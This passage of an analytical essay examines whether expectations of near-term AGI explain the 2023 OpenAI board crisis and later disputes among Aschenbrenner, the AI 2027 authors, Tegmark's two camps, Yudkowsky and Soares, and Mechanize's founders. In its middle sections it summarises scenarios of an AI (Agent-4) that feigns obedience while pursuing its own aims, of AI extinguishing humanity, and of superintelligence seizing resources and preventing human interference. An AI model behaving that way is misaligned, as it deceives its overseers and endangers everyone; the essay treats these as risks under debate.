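The journalist Karen Hao, who spent three days inside OpenAI in 2019 and later wrote *Empire of AI*, a critical history of the company, thinks the factions had always existed there. In a 2025 Democracy Now! interview, *Journalist Karen Hao on Sam Altman, OpenAI & the “Quasi-Religious” Push*, she divides believers in AGI into "boomers", who expect it to bring utopia, and "doomers", who expect it to destroy humanity. Both groups think AGI is coming soon and conclude that they must be the ones to control it. Hao says they clashed "relentlessly and aggressively" over how quickly to build and release the technology, which ultimately led to Altman's removal.

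Hao describes these beliefs as quasi-religious. She often asked boomers and doomers to explain exactly how AGI would lead to the future they expected, and found that they could not. One boomer told her that after AGI "everything becomes perfect". When she asked how AGI would feed people who have no food, he suggested cash payments but was vague about which institutions would make them. The doomers she met believed that human intelligence is entirely computational, so enough data and computing power would eventually reproduce it. They thought digital minds would then learn from one another without the misunderstandings that slow people down, and become a superior species.

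These interviews are good evidence that both kinds of believer existed and that some had thought very little about politics or economics. They are weaker evidence about whether AGI was near, because a researcher who can't say who would hand out the money may still be right about when AGI will arrive. Hao goes too far in saying there is no scientific evidence that anyone can build AGI. OpenAI's staff had watched GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 improve with size, as Amodei had predicted. That didn't prove AGI was coming, but it gave them a reason to expect it, even if some believed with religious fervor.

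In Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI*, Hao said she could not easily tell whether Altman believes in AGI or has just found the belief politically useful. If he doesn't believe in it, he was not a boomer, though he is the most important member of that faction in her account. Her factions also do little to explain the staff letter, since the 95% who signed must have included doomers unless almost none worked there.

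### What the main actors said about dates

Altman and Sutskever had publicly expressed the same view a few months before the crisis. In May 2023 they and Brockman wrote in *Governance of superintelligence*, a note on OpenAI's website, that AI could conceivably exceed expert skill in most fields within ten years. In July, when OpenAI announced the Superalignment team, Sutskever and Leike wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than AGI, "could arrive this decade".

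Both statements are about what could happen, and neither gives a probability. In a talk at Cambridge that autumn, Altman said he thought AGI would require another breakthrough beyond larger language models. Still, he and Sutskever both took seriously the possibility of AGI within ten years, and nothing suggests they disagreed more about the date than about other things.

The evidence is much thinner for the three outside directors, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo, who do not appear to have published forecasts in 2023. McCauley testified in 2026 that doubts about the board's oversight of the company were growing at a time when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher". This implies she expected much more powerful AI fairly soon, but she gave no date and was speaking two and a half years after the event. Describing the crisis as a fight among people who all expected AGI soon therefore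 involves guessing about three of the four people who voted to dismiss Altman.

### Safety against speed

The popular reading began with the first news reports. Silicon UK's *Shear Takes Over As OpenAI Interim Chief, Promises Independent Probe* cites an unnamed Bloomberg source who said that Altman and the board had disagreed about safety, commercialization and the speed of development. Shear denied this almost immediately. He had checked the board's reasons before accepting the job, and he wrote that it "did *not* remove Sam over any specific disagreement on safety". Axios' *OpenAI board names a new interim CEO* (2023) also quotes him as saying that he wasn't crazy enough to take the job without the board's support for commercializing OpenAI's models. The board's choice of a replacement who publicly supported commercialization is hard to square with the view that it wanted to slow OpenAI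 down. Altman later praised Shear's dedication to AI safety, so the two men don't fit opposite camps either.

The law firm WilmerHale then spent about three months reviewing the decision, conducting dozens of interviews and going through more than 30,000 documents. In the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm concluded that the decision arose from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances. The firm found that the directors had acted within their authority but had rushed, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

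OpenAI's new board commissioned this review and never published the full report, and Toner and McCauley complained that the company had released few specifics to justify its conclusion. The new directors also had an obvious interest in a finding that product safety was not the problem. But on the main point, the summary agrees with what Shear had heard from the old board. It also endorses the old board's public statement about Altman's candor as an accurate account of that board's reasons, which a whitewash would be unlikely to do.

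### Candor and control

Toner has given much the same explanation ever since. In video testimony for the 2026 trial, she said there was "no one single cause" and described a pattern of behavior involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight (Fortune, 2026). McCauley testified that the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us".

Some of the examples are weaker than they first sound. Toner told an interviewer in May 2024 that the board had learned about ChatGPT from Twitter, according to Fortune (2024). *An evaluation of Helen Toner’s interview on the TED AI Show* points out that the underlying model had been publicly available for months. Some employees had bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000, so Altman may not have thought the launch worth reporting. But Shivon Zilis, who was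 a director at the time, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" that the release had happened without any communication with the board, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Zilis now works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him.

A more serious allegation is that Altman falsely told other directors in October 2023 that McCauley wanted Toner off the board. Toner had published a paper that criticized OpenAI and praised Anthropic, and Altman wanted her removed. The allegation comes from people familiar with the conversations, who spoke to reporters. Altman says he disagrees very significantly with Toner's recollection. No public document settles the matter.

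Sutskever supplied most of the written evidence. At the outside directors' request, he sent them a 52-page memo whose first page accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He used disappearing email because he feared a leak, and he did not send the memo to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear. The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* shows that most or all of the memo's screenshots came from Murati, and that Sutskever did not check her stories with the other people in them because it "didn't occur" to him. He later said he had learned the importance of firsthand knowledge.

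Murati has since repeated some of her complaints under oath. She testified that Altman told one person one thing and another person the opposite, and that he was at times deceptive with her. But she also testified that she wanted him to remain chief executive and had pressed the directors for a better explanation, because she feared the company would fall apart. Sutskever knew many of the same facts and wanted Altman dismissed. They disagreed about what to do with a dishonest chief executive, and there is no sign that they did so because they had different views on when AGI would arrive.

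Some of Altman's alleged deceptions were about safety procedures. Toner said that he repeatedly gave the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so directors could not know whether those processes worked. According to Futurism's *Under Oath*, Murati testified that Altman had wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. Sutskever's memo included a similar story about GPT-4 Turbo, but he admitted in his deposition that he didn't know whether that model had gone through the safety board. Republic World's *OpenAI Showdown* reports that Sutskever told the court Altman's conduct was "not conducive to safe AGI".

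A director could therefore have worried about safety without objecting to the pace of development. Even someone who wanted OpenAI to move as fast as possible would need to know whether its models had passed their safety reviews. This probably explains why people close to the events can say both that safety was not the issue and that it was important.

Altman's removal also involved a struggle for control. Sutskever had considered removing him for at least a year and had waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". A series of departures in 2023 gave him that majority. If Altman had replaced Toner with an ally, the board would have split three against three, so the attempt to oust her may be a better explanation than any advance in AI for why the other board members acted in November. Sutskever himself had at one point supported removing Toner, which makes it harder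 to divide the participants into those who favored safety and those who favored speed.

When asked about leadership at the end of his deposition, he did connect control with AGI. He said that the person in charge of AGI would most likely be someone very good at getting power, and that choosing that person would be like choosing between politicians. This resembles Hao's observation that believers in AGI think they must control it themselves. Wanting to control AGI is a reason to fight over a company, but like the founders' fear of Google owning AGI, it doesn't depend on believing that AGI is near.

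Employees had other motives. Toner said that some supported Altman because they were about to make a great deal of money by selling shares, and others because they loved their colleagues or feared retaliation. She was explaining away a letter that condemned her, but the share sale was real and would have been worth much less if the company had collapsed.

### If AGI had seemed decades away

Altman's first startup, Loopt, offers one comparison for judging whether a board would have dismissed him for the same conduct if everyone in the company had thought AGI was decades away. The Wall Street Journal reported that senior employees at Loopt twice urged its directors to dismiss him for deceptive and chaotic behavior. Loopt made a location-sharing service for mobile phones, so the complaints almost certainly had nothing to do with AGI. The directors kept him until the company was sold in 2012.

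This suggests that the conflict over honesty could have arisen anywhere but that the dismissal needed a further cause. The comparison is weak, however, because it relies on anonymous recollections of events more than ten years old, and because Loopt's directors had the support of investors who stood to lose money in an upheaval. Toner also said that the startup investor Y Combinator had fired Altman. Its co-founder Paul Graham denies this and says his colleagues only asked Altman to choose between running Y Combinator and running OpenAI, so that episode is of little use as a comparison.

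As early as 2018, Amodei was accusing Altman of deceiving him, and Amodei's colleagues at OpenAI already believed they were working towards AGI, but Altman kept his job. Distrust and a belief in AGI were therefore not enough to remove him. By 2023, expected timelines for AGI had shortened, but the board's membership had also changed, and Sutskever said he had been waiting for the change in the board.

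Belief in AGI certainly mattered, because it shaped how the company was governed. The founders had put a nonprofit in charge because they thought AGI was too important to leave to investors. As a result, directors with no shares could dismiss the head of one of the world's most valuable startups, and one of them could say that destroying the company might serve its mission. Directors of an ordinary software company would be very unlikely to say that. But the founders' reason for this structure would apply even if AGI were far off.

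The best evidence that the expected date of AGI mattered is what people told the board. According to Toner, two executives said in October 2023 that Altman was not the right person "to lead the company to AGI", which implies that AGI might arrive while he was in charge. McCauley's remark about rising stakes supports the same reading. A director who expects AGI soon has less reason to spend a few years coaching a chief executive to be more honest. Yet when lawyers asked Sutskever why the process was rushed, he said that the board was inexperienced, rather than that AGI was near.

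On this evidence, the dispute over Altman's candor would probably have happened even if OpenAI had expected AGI to be far off, but the company would have been less likely to dismiss him, mainly because it would have had a different kind of board. The short timeline may have made the directors less patient, but no public evidence shows that a later forecast would have changed anyone's vote. Notes from the directors' discussions that autumn or the unpublished law firm report might show that.

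Lawyers at the 2026 trial could have asked the directors under oath why they lost faith in Altman, but had little reason to. Musk claimed that OpenAI had abandoned its charitable purpose, and the jury sided with OpenAI, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026), without having to decide why the board had turned against Altman. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had told the lawyers early on that "this is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", ABC News reports. The testimony was therefore likely to contain more about honesty than about AGI, whatever the directors' reasons had been.

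## Opposite advice from people who expect AGI soon

Two people who left OpenAI in the spring of 2024 went on to lead the best-known forecasts of AGI around 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo resigned, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on the Superalignment team, lost his job that April. According to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, he says OpenAI dismissed him for asking outside experts to comment on a safety document, which the company considered a leak. Neither man trusted AI companies to handle AGI well, and both thought AI might take over AI research by about 2027. But Aschenbrenner advised the United States to win the race, while Kokotajlo's group advised it to agree with China to slow down.

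### The argument for winning

In the chapter *From GPT-4 to AGI* of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024) extrapolated trends that had held for about a decade. He estimated that the computing power going into leading models was growing roughly threefold a year and that better algorithms were contributing a similar gain. Together, those rates give roughly a 10,000-fold increase over four years. He forecast an increase of about 100,000-fold for the four years after GPT-4, which requires growth near the top of his ranges. He thought an increase of that size had separated GPT-2, which he compared to a preschooler, from GPT-4, which he compared to a smart high-school student. With another such jump, plus tools and other improvements that turn chatbots into agents, he found it "strikingly plausible" that AI could do the work of an AI researcher or engineer by 2027.

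Hundreds of millions of these artificial researchers could then make a decade's progress in algorithms in a year or less, so Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence before 2030. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, he argued that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive in war as the coalition's 20 to 30 year technological lead in the 1991 Gulf War, because the AI would do decades of weapons research in that time. The American-led coalition defeated the world's fourth-largest army in 100 hours of ground fighting, losing 292 people while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* points out that Dario Amodei has made a similar argument, in which democracies use AI to gain "robust military superiority".

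Aschenbrenner also thought China could catch up because it could make adequate chips, had built about as much generating capacity in a decade as the whole United States has, and could steal algorithms from poorly secured American laboratories. He therefore wanted the United States to tighten security at its laboratories, build the data centers at home and put the work under government direction by 2027 or 2028.

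Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, calls this the largest peacetime nationalisation in American history. Aschenbrenner did not go that far in *The Project*, where he suggested that the laboratories might have a relationship with the Pentagon like Boeing's. He also described his main claim there as "not normative, but descriptive", meaning that the government would step in whether or not anyone advised it to. *Against Aschenbrenner* rejects that defence, arguing that describing a national contest as unavoidable makes it more likely. The objection resembles van Lente's point that technological promises can turn into requirements.

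### The argument for slowing down

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) tells the story of a fictional American company called OpenBrain. It builds on METR's measurements of the length of coding tasks AI could complete. That length doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024, and every four months after that. If the trend kept accelerating, by March 2027 AI could succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a skilled person years.

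In the story, OpenBrain has an AI better than any human programmer by that month, one better than any human AI researcher by August, and superintelligence by December. The forecasters considered 2027 the most likely year for these events, but their median dates were somewhat later (Lifland's for the superhuman programmer was 2030). They have since revised those dates more than once.

Chinese spies steal one of OpenBrain's models in February 2027. By September the company has a much stronger one, Agent-4, that appears obedient but has aims of its own. Its training mostly rewarded success at hard tasks. Outside the few areas where people could check its answers, the training rewarded appearing honest as much as being honest.

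The story then splits into two endings. TBPN Digest's *AI 2027 scenario* (2025) summarises one, in which the race continues and the AI kills everyone with a bioweapon. In the other, the government pools the country's computing power and brings in outside researchers, and OpenBrain returns to a design whose reasoning people can read. Humanity survives, and a committee of company leaders and officials controls the superintelligence. In their summary of the group's work, Rodriguez and Cox describe the two outcomes as extinction and "an irreversible concentration of power", so neither was a future the group wanted.

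*AI 2027* described itself as "not a recommendation or exhortation". Kokotajlo's organisation, the AI Futures Project, published its recommendation, *AI 2040*, in July 2026. In this scenario superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040. Thomas Larsen, who worked on both scenarios, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

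Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of both scenarios, explains the proposed treaty in *Introducing Plan A* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. The two countries would take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few factories can make. They would trace existing chips through customer records and data centers' enormous electricity use, then move the chips to licensed sites where each side's auditors could see what the other was doing.

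Companies keep training models there, under a capability limit that both countries raise at the same pace. In the mid-2030s they stop at AI about as capable as the most brilliant people, and have it work on alignment inside data centers it cannot leave. Even at this slower pace, the economy roughly doubles every year. Alexander thinks accelerationists should be pleased with the plan, since he expects it to cure cancer well before they expect a cure.

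### Where the two arguments part

The two groups agree on much more than when AGI will arrive. Both expect AI to go from human-level research to superintelligence in less than a year, so the difference in takeoff speeds that Ajeya Cotra stresses can't explain their opposite advice. Both expect Chinese spies to get into American laboratories. They also favour similar alignment methods. In *Superalignment*, Aschenbrenner proposes using the first trustworthy automated researchers to work out how to control their more powerful successors. Sutskever and Leike had devised this plan for Aschenbrenner's old team. OpenBrain follows it too, and AI Futures Project still relies on a version of it in *AI 2040*.

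#### Alignment

Aschenbrenner was "incredibly bullish" that alignment was technically solvable. Neural networks often generalise in the way their makers hope. For example, a model trained to behave well in English also tends to behave well in French. In experiments he helped run at OpenAI, a small model supervised a larger one, and the larger one learned some of the intended behaviour from this weaker supervision. He thought there was a reasonable chance that such methods would mostly work on AI somewhat more capable than people.

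He was much less comfortable with the step from there to superintelligence. He imagined a laboratory that catches its AI misbehaving in a test, adjusts the training until the problem seems to go away, and continues because China has just stolen its model. *AI 2027* depicts nearly the same situation, in which the decision to continue leads to disaster.

The disagreement is therefore about how often a story like this ends badly and what else there is to fear. Aschenbrenner wrote that misaligned superintelligence was probably not the biggest danger from AI. He worried more about new weapons, war and a dictatorship that might last for billions of years. AI Futures Project would have genius-level AI work on alignment for several years, whereas Aschenbrenner expected to have months.

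#### The value of a lead

Because time was short, Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to get far enough ahead that it could stop and think. He wrote that a two-year lead would allow a six-month delay at the critical moment, while a two-month lead would leave no margin for safety.

In August 2027 of the *AI 2027* scenario, China is two months behind. American companies control 70% of the world's AI computing power and China only 10%, but theft has cancelled most of the advantage. By Aschenbrenner's own standard, *AI 2027* shows what happens if his plan fails. He could reply that OpenBrain and the government ignored his security advice until it was too late. Kokotajlo and colleagues could reply that real companies were ignoring it too, as Aschenbrenner himself complained.

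They also doubted that leaders who had an advantage would use it to be more cautious. Officials in the story consider a treaty but prefer to increase America's lead, and Chinese overtures fail. The more hopeful ending is the part of *AI 2027* closest to Aschenbrenner's programme, because the government takes charge and the company gives up some speed for safety. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a post on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky helped to found, praises the scenario but finds this ending unbelievable. It calls the race to extinction "the only realistic path presented" and argues that the slowdown depends on "wildly optimistic miracles".

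Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo's group also disagreed about whom to trust with superintelligence. Aschenbrenner did not want chief executives to command it. He thought the safest available option was to put it under American courts, laws and military traditions, because they had restrained power well enough for centuries. Kokotajlo's group saw a small committee in control of superintelligence as part of the danger.

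#### Whether anyone could check a treaty

Aschenbrenner called an early safety treaty "fanciful". He argued that if a lead of a few months could be decisive, each country would be tempted to start a secret crash programme and would fear that the other had already done so. He thought nuclear arms control worked in the 1980s because both sides kept thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by cheating. A deal to hold back on AI would be more like a promise to have no warheads, which one side could quickly exploit by cheating.

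AI Futures Project tried to put numbers on this objection. It estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a country secretly using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. If so, cheating would be far too slow to produce the panic Aschenbrenner predicted. But the estimate depends on how fast algorithms improve, and Alexander lists cheaper training among the reasons why the treaty couldn't last for long. The monitoring equipment would also take a year or two to develop. (Alexander has recommended grants to organisations working on it.)

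Inspection also can't stop a government from openly leaving an AI treaty. Alexander notes that the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years, and that the last big arms treaty between the United States and Russia expired in 2026. If the AI treaty kept both countries' progress equal, a country that left would have little head start, but its exit would put both back in the race.

Both plans end in an agreement with China, and both base its timing on China's weaker position. Aschenbrenner would offer the agreement once America was clearly going to win, when China would have no better choice. The AI Futures Project would offer it earlier, because a country that is losing should welcome an enforced tie.

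According to SmarterX, the fictional presidential candidates in *AI 2040* choose among a verified slowdown, a contest with China led by an American coalition, strict regulation that uses up America's lead, an almost unregulated race, and a worldwide halt. Aschenbrenner recommends the coalition but is also willing to use up some of the lead. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement suspected that politicians would find a simpler answer and take over the companies, which is close to what Aschenbrenner had predicted.

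#### How much of this is disagreement about risk?

An invented calculation can separate these premises. Suppose a government can race at once or try for a treaty first. Let w be the chance of a good outcome if it races, f the chance if it seeks a treaty and fails, and g the chance if the treaty holds. Seeking a treaty is worthwhile if its chance of success is greater than

(w − f) / (g − f)

| View | w | f | g | Seek a treaty if its chance exceeds |
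|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic about alignment, and thinks failed talks would squander the lead | 70% | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| Optimistic about alignment, and thinks failed talks would cost little | 70% | 68% | 90% | 9% |
| Pessimistic about alignment | 5% | 3% | 90% | 2% |

Suppose everyone agrees that a treaty has a one-in-five chance of succeeding. An optimist who fears losing the lead would refuse to try for one, while the pessimist would think it reckless not to try. Their very different estimates of the danger are enough to explain their opposite advice. But the two optimists give racing the same odds and still disagree about the treaty, so people who agree about the risk from AGI can still disagree about policy because of their views about China or diplomacy. The calculation doesn't include a date for AGI, although a short timeline would make it harder to try one plan and then the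 other.

### Two statements and two camps

People who call themselves part of the AI safety movement are split in the same way. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, published a one-sentence statement that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority on the level of pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, who lead companies trying to build AGI, and many people who want those companies to stop.

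In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a statement that was harder for companies to accept. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. The physicist Max Tegmark, who leads the institute, writes in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* (2025) that he invited the chief executives of all the leading US AI companies to sign, and none did.

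Tegmark concludes that the movement contains two camps. People in Camp A think superintelligence is inevitable because of capitalism, weak regulation, China or some mixture of these, so their own company or country should build it first and do so safely. People in Camp B think nobody should race to build it, because that would probably lead to loss of control, tyranny or extinction. He finds that Camp A tends to favour voluntary commitments, while Camp B wants binding safety standards like those for medicines.

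The signatures show that both camps take extinction seriously, but not that they agree on how likely it is. Someone who puts the risk at 1% could sign the first statement as sincerely as someone who puts it at 90%. The camps may therefore disagree widely about the size of the danger as well as about what to do.

Tegmark's link between camps and policies doesn't fit everyone either. Aschenbrenner belongs in Camp A because he wants America to win the race, but he rejects corporate self-regulation and wants the state in charge. The AI Futures Project wants to stop the current race but also wants existing companies to build genius-level AI under supervision. One commenter on Tegmark's post would put everyone who opposes racing under current conditions in Camp B, whether they want superintelligence later or never. The group that never wants it is small, and another commenter names Émile Torres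 as its best-known member.

#### People who refuse to choose

Many who replied to Tegmark disliked the question in his title. Raemon, a regular contributor to LessWrong, agreed that the disagreement was real and important but thought that asking people to pick a side would harden it. Another commenter pointed to climate change, which Americans doubted more as the evidence grew because the subject had become part of people's political identity. A third doubted the comparison because most other countries did not divide over climate change as Americans did.

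Some people thought the division left out what they believed. One wanted governments to coordinate, but also wanted safety research in case they failed, and thought a relatively responsible company shouldn't stop on its own. People usually defend working at a company such as Anthropic in the same way, arguing that a careful developer that drops out leaves the race to careless ones. A member of the campaign group PauseAI, firmly in Camp B, wrote that an Anthropic employee could reasonably sign the 2025 statement and that the two of them should cooperate.

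Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, refused to sign for a different reason. He wanted thoughtful regulation, but he considered the statement too vague to turn into law because nobody agrees on what superintelligence is or how working towards it differs from developing AI in general. He also feared that a ban would drive the work into secrecy, which he thought would be terrible for safety. Tegmark responds to the complaint about vagueness by saying that legislators usually settle definitions after agreeing that they want a ban. Another signatory of the 2023 statement liked the demand for scientific consensus but not the one for public support, and pointed out that seat belts and the smallpox vaccine were once unpopular.

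Someone else divided the camps by which task people thought was closer to impossible. One group tries to make superintelligence safe because they believe they can't stop the race, while another tries to stop the race because they believe they can't make superintelligence safe during one. A third group is unsure and supports both efforts. This division explains more than Tegmark's because it can account for two people who are equally afraid of superintelligence working on opposite projects.

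### The case for stopping everyone

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, made the fullest case for Camp B in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that companies grow AI systems more than they design them. Engineers adjust billions of numbers until a system performs well, but they don't know what aims this has given it. They compare this to evolution, which shaped people to seek energy-rich food. People now satisfy the resulting taste for sweetness with sweeteners that contain no energy. An AI's aims could differ from what it was trained to do in equally odd ways.

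A superintelligence with almost any such aims would do better with more resources and without human interference, and it would be able to take the resources and prevent the interference. Engineers in other fields learn from their failures, but the first failure with an AI strong enough to defeat humanity would leave nobody to learn from it. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore conclude that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone will die. They want governments to ban its development worldwide, monitor large collections of AI chips and be ready to use force against any data center that violates the ban. They do not predict a year, because they think the outcome is much easier to foresee than its date.

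This conclusion removes the reason for the race Aschenbrenner advocates. A decisive military advantage is worth having only if the country that builds the AI can control it. If nobody can, America gains nothing by building it before China does, and both governments have the same selfish reason to stop.

Safety-minded readers who disagreed with the book mostly attacked its politics. A self-described Camp A sympathiser who replied to Tegmark thought the book ignored the state of American government and the difficulty of enforcing a ban while Russia was at war and China was threatening Taiwan. This reader preferred something modelled on the nuclear agreements with Russia and Iran, though Alexander cites both as examples of how such deals collapse. In the comments on Astral Codex Ten, one reader called a voluntary halt "a completely obvious non-starter", and another recommended Aschenbrenner's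 essay as a serious argument that the race with China is real.

A commenter under Tegmark's post supported a halt by citing China's 2021 ban on for-profit tutoring, which shrank the industry by about 80% even though parents were competing fiercely with one another. The example shows that a determined government can stop a race among its own citizens, but not that two governments can stop one between themselves, which is what the critics doubted.

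The Camp A sympathiser also objected to the book's claim that humanity gets only one try, arguing that developers could learn a good deal from AI that falls just short of superintelligence. *AI 2040* relies on the same idea in its proposal to study genius-level AI in sealed data centers, but it would allow years for this. The book also had admirers among working researchers. One, who was doing alignment research on the assumption that the race would continue, had spent time and money promoting it.

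### How harsh the exchanges became

Aschenbrenner criticized both sides. He disagreed with safety advocates about alignment and China. In *Parting Thoughts*, he called the thinking of "doomers" ossified and their proposals "naive and unworkable", and complained of "rabid claims" that doom was 99% certain. He was ruder about effective accelerationists, whom he called "a sham" and "dilettantes", partly because he thought they didn't believe AGI was coming at all. He wrote that "in their attempt to deny the risks, they deny AGI", leaving themselves with nothing more exciting than better chatbots.

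*Against Aschenbrenner* is as severe about his ideas, and accuses his essay of promoting "a dangerous narrative".

The angriest exchanges under Tegmark's post were about sincerity. One commenter, TsviBT, compared people who defend racing to the statisticians who once denied that smoking causes cancer. Others described a middle group that wanted to fund both approaches. TsviBT called that group "fake" and said many people who claimed to work on alignment were doing nothing useful for it while supporting the race. A defender of the group answered that Open Philanthropy's grants plainly went to both causes. Another commenter said Camp A's members were not immoral for holding their view, but somebody had to tell them their plan would kill everyone. One participant complained that a single person had downvoted all their comments in the discussion.

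This dispute was mild in conduct and led to no lawsuits or dismissals comparable to those at OpenAI. Aschenbrenner thanked Jan Leike and several other well-known safety researchers for discussions that shaped his essay. Kokotajlo's group invited criticism of *AI 2027*, offered prizes for rival scenarios, and later had a civil exchange with Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who think AI will change society much more slowly.

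The most serious sign of intimidation came from an employee of a leading AI firm, who told Tegmark that he would have signed the 2025 statement but was afraid for his career. Barak replied that he didn't expect anyone at OpenAI to suffer for signing, and encouraged colleagues who agreed with the statement to sign it. Others in the discussion pointed out that he couldn't promise what their managers would do in the future.

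That fear suggests a simpler explanation for some of the split: people support racing because they profit from it. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) reported that Aschenbrenner had founded an investment firm focused on AGI by the time he published his essay. He also wrote of doing well from a large bet on the chipmaker Nvidia. The chief executives who declined to sign run companies that a ban would damage. Yet financial interest doesn't divide the sides neatly. Alexander's *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, lists a venture capitalist on Kokotajlo's team whose firm invested early in Anthropic, and Tegmark warns against assuming that company funding determines which camp someone belongs to. Financial interest better explains the chief executives' decision not to sign than the arguments among bloggers and independent researchers.

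One of Tegmark's commenters is a rare example of someone who changed sides while still expecting AGI by the same date. In early 2017 this person told several people at MIRI that neural networks would obviously lead to AGI by 2027, and lost respect for them when they were unconvinced. The commenter remembers feeling "how stupid are you?" The commenter then wanted to build AGI "before someone evil" did, and assumed that researchers would solve alignment like any other technical problem. Discovering how hard alignment was changed the commenter's mind. The commenter now supports Camp B's efforts to stop the race, but expects them to fail and so still looks for ways to make Camp A's AI safe. The commenter also still feels a resentment towards MIRI that began with their disagreement about when AGI would arrive.

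## Disputes in which one side does not expect AGI soon

Disagreement about when AGI will arrive can also cause bad feeling, as that commenter's resentment of MIRI shows. Some well-known accelerationists have long timelines or don't state any, and some of the angriest arguments about AI have involved critics who think talk of AGI is nonsense.

### A startup with a twenty-year forecast

In April 2025 Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, who had all worked at the research group Epoch AI, announced a startup called Mechanize. It would build simulated workplaces where AI agents could practise whole jobs. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) noted that the world's workers earn about $60 trillion a year, and wrote that they wanted to bring about the abundance of a fully automated economy "as soon as possible".

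Nine days later, in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) put his median date for the full automation of remote work about 20 years away and gave it a 30% chance of happening within ten. No benchmark measures how much remote work AI can do, so he looked at revenue. He estimated that employers worldwide pay about $20 trillion a year for work people could do from home, and asked when the chipmaker Nvidia would take in that much. If its revenue kept growing exponentially, it would reach that figure in seven or eight years. But since early 2023 its annual revenue had grown by a steady $20 billion each quarter, and at that rate it would take about 250 years. Erdil expected something in between, because rapid exponential growth usually slows down. Internet companies doubled their combined revenue every year in the 1990s but, after inflation, have doubled it at most twice since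 2000.

A rough estimate of computing power gave a similar date. Erdil estimated that if chip prices keep falling at the present rate, in 20 years $10 trillion a year would pay for about ten times the computing power of all human brains. That is about 25,000 times what Nvidia's data-center chips could supply at the end of 2024.

Erdil's main disagreement with *AI 2027* was about AI that speeds up AI research. He thought that automating a researcher's job would be about as hard as automating remote work in general, and that automated researchers would soon run short of computing power and data for their experiments. He admitted that these arguments were "not very strong". He still saw a 10% chance that, within the next decade, algorithmic progress would speed up tenfold for at least a few months without much new hardware.

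The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Erdil and Besiroglu around the time of the launch, and titled the opening part "AGI will take another 3 decades". Erdil and Barnett had also compared their differing timelines on an Epoch AI podcast before they founded the company, so a shared timeline doesn't seem to have united them. These forecasts come from early 2025, and the founders may now expect automation sooner. But they chose to accelerate AI when at least two of them thought AGI was decades away.

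### Why hurry?

In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that societies discover technologies in a roughly fixed order whatever anyone decides. They cite Charles Hall and Paul Héroult, who independently found the same way to make aluminum in 1886, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray, whose lawyers filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day. They also cite the Aztecs, who developed irrigation, street grids and currency with no contact with Europe. Barnett and his coauthors say governments can hold back a technology such as nuclear power, because coal and gas do the same job, but fail when a technology has no substitute, as with nuclear weapons. They think human cloning, which looks like an exception, would take decades to give anyone an advantage.

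They conclude that somebody will automate all work, and that people should be glad, because automation could produce cures that greatly extend billions of lives. On this view, each year of delay means more deaths, whether AGI is five years away or thirty. Sam Altman also argued from inevitability in his 2015 email to Elon Musk, and his argument didn't depend on a short timeline either.

The historical examples are stronger evidence that an invention will arrive than that people cannot affect its timing. Barnett and his co-founders concede that regulation can cause delay, which is what many of their opponents want. Luke Drago, another startup founder, argues in *Technocalvinism* that people can still choose which technologies to develop first. He objects to the co-founders' determinism rather than their predicted dates.

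Other responses were harsher. Fortune reported that Holly Elmore, executive director of the campaign group PauseAI US, told Besiroglu, "You are a traitor." The word implies that she had thought he was on her side. Besiroglu had co-founded Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies where AI is heading, and Elmore called his new company the opposite of keeping the world safe from powerful AI. Other people were upset about jobs. The Star's *This AI company wants to take your job* (2025), which first appeared in The New York Times, begins by observing that technology executives used to have "the decency to lie" about replacing workers.

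The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz disagreed with the founders but could see why they had started the company. In *You Better Mechanize*, he wrote that they expected AGI to be relatively far off, didn't mind outcomes that he minded very much, and thought the safety problems would be remarkably easy to solve. He considered these views more than enough to explain their decision, so a shorter timeline alone might not have changed it.

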